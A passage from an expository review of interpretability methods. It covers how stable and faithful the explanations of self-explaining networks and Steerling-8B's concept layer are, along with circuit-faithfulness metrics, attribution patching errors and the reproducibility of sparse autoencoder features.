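SENN's coefficients describe how the network combines its concepts, but not how it detects them. The concept encoder is itself an opaque neural network. In the MNIST model, it has the same convolutional layers as the network that computes the coefficients, so it could do much of the classification. It could even classify the digit by itself and output a concept that means "this is a 7", which would then get a constant coefficient of 1. The explanation would be faithful to the sum, but it wouldn't show how the network recognized the 7. The decoder makes this less likely because it needs other information to rebuild the image, but it doesn't rule it out.

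In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) attacked the encoder directly. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts and altered an image of a 9 until its concept values resembled those of a 2. The network still predicted 9, and the coefficients hardly changed. Across the test set, the concept values of an altered image usually differed less from those of a different digit than the concept values of two ordinary images of the same digit differ from each other.

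The stability ratio can't detect this attack. It divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts, so a larger change in the concepts makes the model look more stable. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem in PrototypeDL, a network that compares an image with 15 learned examples. Its coefficients are constant, so its ratio is always 0, the best possible score. Yet an altered image of a 2 was closest to a learned example of a 0, while the network still labelled it 2.

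These attacks kept the predicted class the same but let the class scores change. If the concepts change and the coefficients don't, the scores will usually change, so the new explanation may partly be an accurate account of the new scores. The changes to the images were also fairly large, up to 0.3 per pixel, almost a third of the range if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The attacks show that SENN's explanations are less stable than the ratio suggests, but not that they are unfaithful to how the network combines its concepts.

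The replication was more discouraging about intelligibility. Elbaghdadi and colleagues wrote their own version of SENN and reached similar accuracy, 98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS, though the penalty lowered accuracy more than the original paper reported. They struggled to find an example whose explanation made sense, and such examples weren't typical. They also criticised the prototypes, because showing the images that activate a concept least would be just as defensible and could lead a reader to interpret the concept differently. Limiting the number of active concepts also doesn't stop one concept from mixing, say, thickness and roundness.

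Their own version learns concepts that vary independently of one another, and illustrates each by changing its value and redrawing the digit. One concept seemed to control a digit's width and another its angle. These illustrations are easier to follow than a grid of prototypes, but some of the concepts still overlapped.

A later paper, *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), compared five SENN concepts with four features that people had named. One concept corresponded to vertical lines (a correlation of 0.71), one to horizontal lines (0.71) and one to loops (0.57). The other two matched none of the four features. But the "vertical line" concept also had a correlation of −0.69 with curvature, so "not curved" would describe it almost as well. A reader who saw only its prototypes would have little basis for choosing between the two names.

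Researchers have continued to develop the design. In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) allow only three relations between a feature and a class: positive, negative or neutral. They use about five features per class and report that the network keeps most or all of an ordinary network's accuracy on more complex images. Such simple relations are easy to read, but as PrototypeDL shows, fixed coefficients don't make the features stable. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) applies SENN to a system that distributes a mobile network's capacity. Its stated stability measure uses the change in the model's output instead of the change in the coefficients, so it measures the stability of the predictions rather than the explanations.

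### Building explanations into a language model

The most ambitious recent attempt is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the AI company Guide Labs. The company describes it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026, the paper that defines faithfulness as agreement plus validity. For a stated set of changes and a tolerance ξ, agreement requires

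|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ

Here Δℓ is the actual change in an output score after one of the stated changes, and Δℓ̂ is the change the explanation predicts. Validity means that training prepared the model for the stated changes.

Agreement resembles infidelity, but it limits the largest error instead of averaging the squared errors. In the film review, the Shapley values of 0.4 and 0.3 are wrong by 0.3 when a tester deletes either word alone and exact when the tester deletes both. The occlusion values are exact for either word alone and wrong by 0.6 for both. With a tolerance of 0.3, only the Shapley values agree with the model on all three deletions. If the stated changes include only single deletions and the tolerance is 0.1, only the occlusion values agree with the model.

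The paper adds three conditions for a model to count as inherently interpretable. The explained quantities must be part of the computation that produces the output, their labels must describe them accurately, and together they must account for a stated share of the prediction.

Guide Labs used the training task to make Steerling-8B's predictions valid when words are missing. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in tokens (words or parts of words) hidden behind a mask symbol. A tester can therefore mask a word without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

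Agreement comes from a layer just before the output, which splits the model's internal state into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, combines about 33,700 concepts whose labels the developers fixed before training. The second, û, combines about three times as many concepts that the model learns without labels. The third, ε, is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the score for a token y, with output weights W_y, is the sum of three contributions:

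ℓ_y = k̂ᵀW_y + ûᵀW_y + εᵀW_y

If the concept "sports" contributes 2 to the score for "goal", removing that contribution at this layer lowers the score by exactly 2. This is SENN's additive rule on a much larger scale. However, the sum would be exact even if the concepts did nothing, because ε is defined as the remainder. Guide Labs therefore had to train the model to use its concepts. Separate losses train it to detect the labelled concepts, capture the rest in the unlabelled ones and keep the two groups independent. Guide Labs also randomly switched off ε during training so that the model wouldn't depend on it.

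### How well did it work?

After the main stages of training, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the model's output scores. This figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a reader can understand from the labels. A model that used only unlabelled concepts could score 100%. Guide Labs could have raised the figure to 100% by removing ε, but kept ε because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

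Guide Labs tested its labels with people, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had not done. Nine annotators saw lists of words unusually common in texts about a concept, and tried to name the concept. They rated 55% of the lists they saw as forming a recognisable concept and 17% as incoherent. In a second test, with 34 concepts, annotators rated from 1 to 5 how well different labels fitted the words. Labels written by a language model averaged 3.98, labels written by other people averaged 3.50, and labels borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

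This is good evidence that people can understand many of the labels. But the word lists came from annotated texts, so the study doesn't show that the trained model uses each concept as its label suggests. To test this, Guide Labs had another language model rate how well each concept's label matched the tokens that the concept promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Neither test measured whether the explanations help anyone predict or correct the model.

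The first attempt to steer Steerling-8B shows why validity needs attention. Steering means adding a concept's direction to the internal state so that the model writes about that concept. After the first stage of training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the addition, so putting a concept on the path to the output was evidently not enough to make every change to it predictable. Guide Labs attributes this to the absence of such additions in training, and added short phases that trained the model to respond to them. In a controlled comparison, these phases raised the concept-expression score only from 1.21 to 1.24 out of 2, but raised text quality from 0.99 to 1.14.

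The loss in performance is harder to measure. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size. Guide Labs presents this as competitive because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. But they also differed in their data and design, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts.

Guide Labs' experiments with smaller models are more informative, because they compared the same designs with and without the concept layer. The layer changed the rate of improvement only slightly over a thousandfold range of computation, and the paper concludes that the resulting loss in performance doesn't grow with scale. Larger runs also tended to do better on all four of the paper's interpretability measures. The layer makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. This handicaps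 the smallest models, so the trend may look more favourable than it is.

The paper's five conditions do not include stability. Replacing one word in a prompt with a near-synonym could shift contributions from some concepts to others without violating any of the conditions, and none of the four measures would detect the change. SENN did have a penalty aimed at stability, though an imperfect one. Neither design has been shown to meet all three properties.

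### Should explanations be built in or added afterwards?

The main argument for building explanations into a model is that post-hoc methods assume properties that ordinary training doesn't provide, such as nearly linear behaviour over realistic changes and experience with incomplete inputs. In a survey of self-interpretable networks, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) likewise attribute growing interest in these networks to risks to robustness and fidelity, but they describe the research as fragmented and reliant on task-specific designs.

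The argument about retraining is weaker. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that a fixed list of concepts keeps explanations comparable from one training run to the next. A fixed list keeps the concept names the same, but their contributions can still change. If two concepts overlap, as two records of an applicant's income would, the model can rely on the first after one run and on the second after another. The paper accepts that some overlap among its concepts is unavoidable.

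Built-in explanations also cover only part of the computation. Steerling-8B's concept layer can show that "sports" raised the score for a word, but not how the earlier layers computed the relevance of "sports". To trace an output back to the prompt, Guide Labs uses integrated gradients, a post-hoc method, with the mask as the baseline. The mask appears in training, but the method also evaluates points partway between a mask and a word, which do not. As Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge, post-hoc explanation may be the only option for a model that already exists.

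The case for building explanations into a model is strongest when the raw features already mean something to the reader. A lender with a table of incomes, debts and payment records can use those features directly as SENN's concepts, so the explanation doesn't depend on an encoder. The lender would still have to check that the coefficients are stable and that applicants can use them, but each feature's contribution to the score would be exact. For images and text, someone has to supply the concepts or a network has to learn them, so a built-in explanation is exact only for the step from concepts to prediction.

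## Do the three properties apply to explanations of a language model's internals?

Steerling-8B's built-in explanations don't cover the model's earlier layers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain this kind of hidden computation, usually in models that nobody designed to be interpretable. Two kinds of explanation are common:

- **Circuits:** a circuit is a set of internal components, and the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLPs, which process each position separately.
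- **Autoencoder features:** a sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained on the language model's activations, the numbers that its components output. It rewrites each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few features chosen from thousands. People or other language models then try to name each feature from the texts that activate it.

The three properties apply to both, with some changes:

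| Property | Circuit | Autoencoder feature |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone reproduces the model's output | Altering the feature changes the output as predicted |
| Stability | A new search with other prompts or settings finds the same circuit | Retraining the autoencoder with another seed finds the same feature |
| Intelligibility | The parts are few and people can describe their roles | People can name the feature, and the name fits |

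### Does the circuit reproduce the output?

The most studied circuit handles indirect objects. Given "After Anna and Tom met, Tom gave the keys to", a language model should continue with "Anna". Researchers measure this by the logit difference, the raw score for "Anna" minus the raw score for "Tom". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, test a circuit in three steps:

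1. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, in which a third name replaces the second "Tom", and save all the activations.
2. Run the model on the normal prompt, but give every connection outside the circuit its saved value.
3. Compare the result with the whole model's:

faithfulness = (m − b′)/(b − b′)

Here m is the logit difference with only the circuit intact, b is the whole model's logit difference on the normal prompt, and b′ is its logit difference on the corrupted prompt. If these are 3.4, 4 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.85. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that reach this level with 1% to 2% of the model's connections. The test resembles the sufficiency test for text rationales, except that it keeps a subset of connections instead of words.

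Faithfulness tests of circuits have the same weakness, because the score depends on what replaces the parts of the model outside the circuit. The original test of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, replaced those parts with their average activations and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried other reasonable choices, such as replacing connections instead of whole components, or using values from a single other prompt. The circuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination of choices.

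Even the order of averaging and dividing matters. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 9 for the whole model, and 2 and 7 for the circuit. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 90%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 200% and 78%, which average 139%.

A tiny transformer with a known program shows why no one way of replacing a connection's value is always correct. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are x's, and one of its connections carries only the characters' positions. Positions are the same in every text, so replacing the connection's value with the one from another text changes nothing, and by this test the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. Replacing the value with zero removes the positions, and by that test the connection does belong. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement partly defines the task.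 Whether the circuit should include the connection depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the behaviour.

### What a high score can hide

On one test set of 26,000 prompts, GPT-2 small got the indirect object wrong only 225 times, so a circuit that always gave the right answer would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore scored correct answers and errors separately. With average activations as the replacement, four circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The original hand-made circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors.

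A model often favors its wrong answers only narrowly, so a small disturbance can flip them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers favored by equally narrow margins, several gaps on multiple-choice science questions shrank, but the gaps for indirect objects remained. Restoring 63 omitted combinations of attention head and text position to the hand-made circuit raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. So the circuit had left out parts that help decide the model's answer, and anyone using it to find out why the model fails would have missed them.

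A circuit can also combine two separate mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched for a single circuit using an equal mix of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Circuits found using only one task scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other. This suggests that the model handles the two tasks differently, which the mixed circuit's scores alone would not have revealed.

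### Same answers, different steps

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer on a stated set of inputs.

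For example, suppose a model adds a and b and then triples the sum. An explanation that triples each number and then adds the results always gives the same output as the model, so its behavioural faithfulness is perfect. But it describes a different calculation. When a = 1 and b = 2, the model's intermediate value is 3, while the explanation's are 3 and 6. The explanation would therefore mislead anyone who wanted to edit the model's intermediate value.

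The circuit test measures only the model's output, so it doesn't check the researchers' description of each head's job. A circuit consists of the model's own parts, which is an advantage over a separate approximation such as LIME's linear model, but those parts may work differently once a tester has replaced everything around them. In the indirect-object circuit, some backup heads start copying names when a tester disables the heads that normally do it, which can make the main heads look less important than they are.

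### Estimating importance with a gradient

To find a circuit, researchers need to know how much each component affects the model's output. Activation patching measures this directly by replacing one activation with its value from the corrupted prompt and recording the change. Every replacement requires another run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to test for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

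Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward runs and one backward run. If the activation is a on the normal prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, and L is the output measure, then

estimated change = (a′ − a) · ∇L(a)

This is gradient times input with a baseline, moved inside the network, and it fails in the same way when a function has levelled off. Attention weights are a common case. If only one of the scores behind them varies, the weight follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is that score. Suppose s is 6 on the normal prompt and −2 on the corrupted one, and the output equals the weight. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, but the curve is almost flat at s = 6, with a slope of 0.0025. Attribution patching multiplies that slope by −8:

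| Method | Estimated change in output |
|---|---|
| Gradient at s = 6 | −0.02 |
| Gradient and curvature at s = 6 | −0.10 |
| Average of five gradients between −2 and 6 | −0.78 |
| Exact replacement | −0.88 |

The gradient misses nearly all of the effect. Averaging gradients along the path recovers most of it, because some points lie on the steep part of the curve. Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, borrows this idea from integrated gradients and also uses five steps. It moves the whole input from corrupted to normal, not just the activation in question, so more steps wouldn't necessarily make it exact.

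They compared the circuits from both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching on all six. On subject–verb agreement, plain attribution patching's circuits were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 connections. But on indirect object identification, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

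Kramár and colleagues deal with flat attention curves by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. They also found that the estimate can fail when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel. If these are 1 and −0.9, the true total is 0.1, but a 10% error that changes the indirect effect to −0.99 reduces the estimate to 0.01. To fix this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so a cancellation that depends on one layer no longer hides the component. They then patch the highest-ranked components to measure their effects exactly. This removes components that only looked important, but it doesn't recover important ones that ranked too low to be patched.

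*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a way to detect unreliable estimates. The leading error in the estimate is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and Wang divide the size of this term by the size of the original estimate, and flag the estimate if the result is above 0.3. In the attention example the result is about 4, so the estimate is correctly flagged. Adding the term to the estimate hardly helps there, because the curvature at one point predicts the value at a distant point no better than the slope does. They therefore also split the replacement into several smaller steps and correct the estimate at each step.

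The table shows the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller corrections | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too slow to run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
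| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

The corrections work very well in the first two rows, but the error on factual recall stays above 60% with every method. A single correction made the Pythia estimate for indirect objects much worse. So a gradient can be a good way to draw up a shortlist, but researchers have to check how well it works for each model and task.

### Does a new search find the same circuit?

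In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) first measured how much a connection's importance varies between prompts. The standard deviation was often close to half the average with exact patching, and often exceeded the average with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate importance. The instability therefore comes partly from the model and partly from the gradient estimate.

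They then searched for circuits repeatedly and compared them by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits with ten connections each, seven of them shared, have a similarity of 7/13, or 0.54. Across three models and three tasks, the average similarity was 0.56 when they resampled the prompts and about 0.8 when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

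Changing the method's settings had a much larger effect. In one comparison on indirect objects, a circuit of nine connections and one of six shared only one connection, a similarity of 0.07. But every circuit in that comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and bad explanations shouldn't be expected to agree with each other. A comparison on a task about years is more troubling. One circuit had 10 connections and another had 28, with only three in common, yet they disagreed with the model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. Two circuits can therefore perform about equally well and give different explanations, like retrained models that rank features differently.

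Circuits can also change for a good reason. As with heat maps, the circuit should change if the model handles an active and a passive sentence differently. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject of a task and searched for a circuit on each variant. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did each circuit work on the other variant. In 86 pairs just one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did.

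A moderate overlap between two circuits does not show whether they do the same job. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category shared 58% of their components. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. Jaccard similarity counts all connections equally, although a few can be essential while hundreds of others hardly matter. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) therefore measures stability under resampling separately from faithfulness. It also checks whether paraphrasing the prompt changes a circuit's score, since a paraphrase should leave the answer unchanged.

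### Does a new seed find the same features?

Autoencoder features are also unstable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its direction and its match's had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. On Pythia-160M, a small model, the autoencoders shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared 30%.

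Many of the unshared features were still easy to name. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicts which texts activate the feature. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words. A clear name does not guarantee that another training run would find the feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

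Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a less pessimistic picture in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with 30% or 42%, because the models, layers and matching rules differed. Most features came back either almost always or almost never. Removing features that almost never came back did less damage to next-word prediction than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

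Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of unstable features cover much the same region of activation space from one run to the next. For example, one run might find three features that point along the three edges of a cube from one corner, while another finds a feature along the cube's diagonal from that corner. The diagonal feature's cosine similarity with each edge is 0.58, so it counts as missing from the first run, although the three edge features together can represent it perfectly. The group is more stable than its members, as with two records of one applicant's income, but it is also harder to name.

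### Can people read the parts?

The hand-made indirect-object circuit has 26 attention heads, sorted into groups with names such as "name movers" and "S-inhibition heads", and a patient reader can follow it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the circuit EAP-IG found for the same task has 6,498 connections, about 20% of the model's total. It reproduced 41.7% of the model's errors, compared with 15.2% for the hand-made circuit, but it is too large for anyone to understand as a whole. Keeping an explanation short conflicts with making it faithful at least as much here as it does when the explanation is for a loan applicant.

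For autoencoder features, researchers mostly rely on automatic scores like the 0.87 above, in which a language model uses the label to guess which texts activate the feature. These scores measure whether the label fits the feature's activity, not whether a person would understand the label or whether the feature affects the output as the label suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues, who got plausible automatic explanations even from autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights. As with heat maps in the weight-randomisation check, a plausible label therefore can't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

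### Do attribution methods work on internal features?

Since names are weak evidence, one could instead score autoencoder features with the methods developed for pixels and words. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 small and sentences from film reviews. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict a review's sentiment from the autoencoder's features, and explained them with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. To check the scores, they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

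| Classifier and method | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: SHAP (the other two are identical) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear: the classifier's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network: SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network: integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

SHAP's scores were weakly related to how much a feature mattered and not significantly related to whether it pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". On the neural network, the three methods agreed with one another far better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

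But the experiment doesn't show that SHAP caused the mismatch. The scores explain the classifier, while the test alters GPT-2, which may not use the features as the classifier does. SHAP is exact for the linear classifier, so the mismatch there must have another cause. The poor result for direction also has an arithmetical cause. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For a linear classifier, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activation in those sentences and in a background sample. Both samples came from the same dataset, so the difference and its sign are mostly due to chance. The classifier's weights don't have this problem, and they did much better on direction.

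A further experiment tested SHAP on edits with a known effect. When the researchers added a clause with clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too small to detect.

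### Which lessons carry over?

The warnings about faithfulness tests apply to explanations of a language model's internals with little change. As with a deletion test, a circuit's score needs to be reported with what replaced the removed parts, and a circuit can score well on average but still fail on individual cases.

The out-of-distribution problem is milder for language model internals. A grey square is unlike an image network's usual inputs, but a patched activation usually comes from the same model running on a real prompt. The combination of activations may still never occur naturally, since part of the network is processing one prompt and part another. Circuit researchers can also check gradients more easily, because a pair of prompts specifies exactly which change the gradient should predict. They can make that change and see whether the prediction was right.

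Stability scores based on tiny amounts of input noise transfer badly to language models, because text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A tester has to use a different prompt instead, for example by replacing "Anna" with "Tom", and show that the model treats the two prompts alike before counting a changed circuit as a fault in the explanation.

People also judge plausibility differently for a model's internals. They have strong views about which part of a photograph shows a dog, but no intuition about which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads should matter, so they are less likely to accept a circuit just because it highlights the parts they expected. Labelling a head a "name mover" or a feature "deception" brings back this risk, because readers will then judge the explanation by the label.
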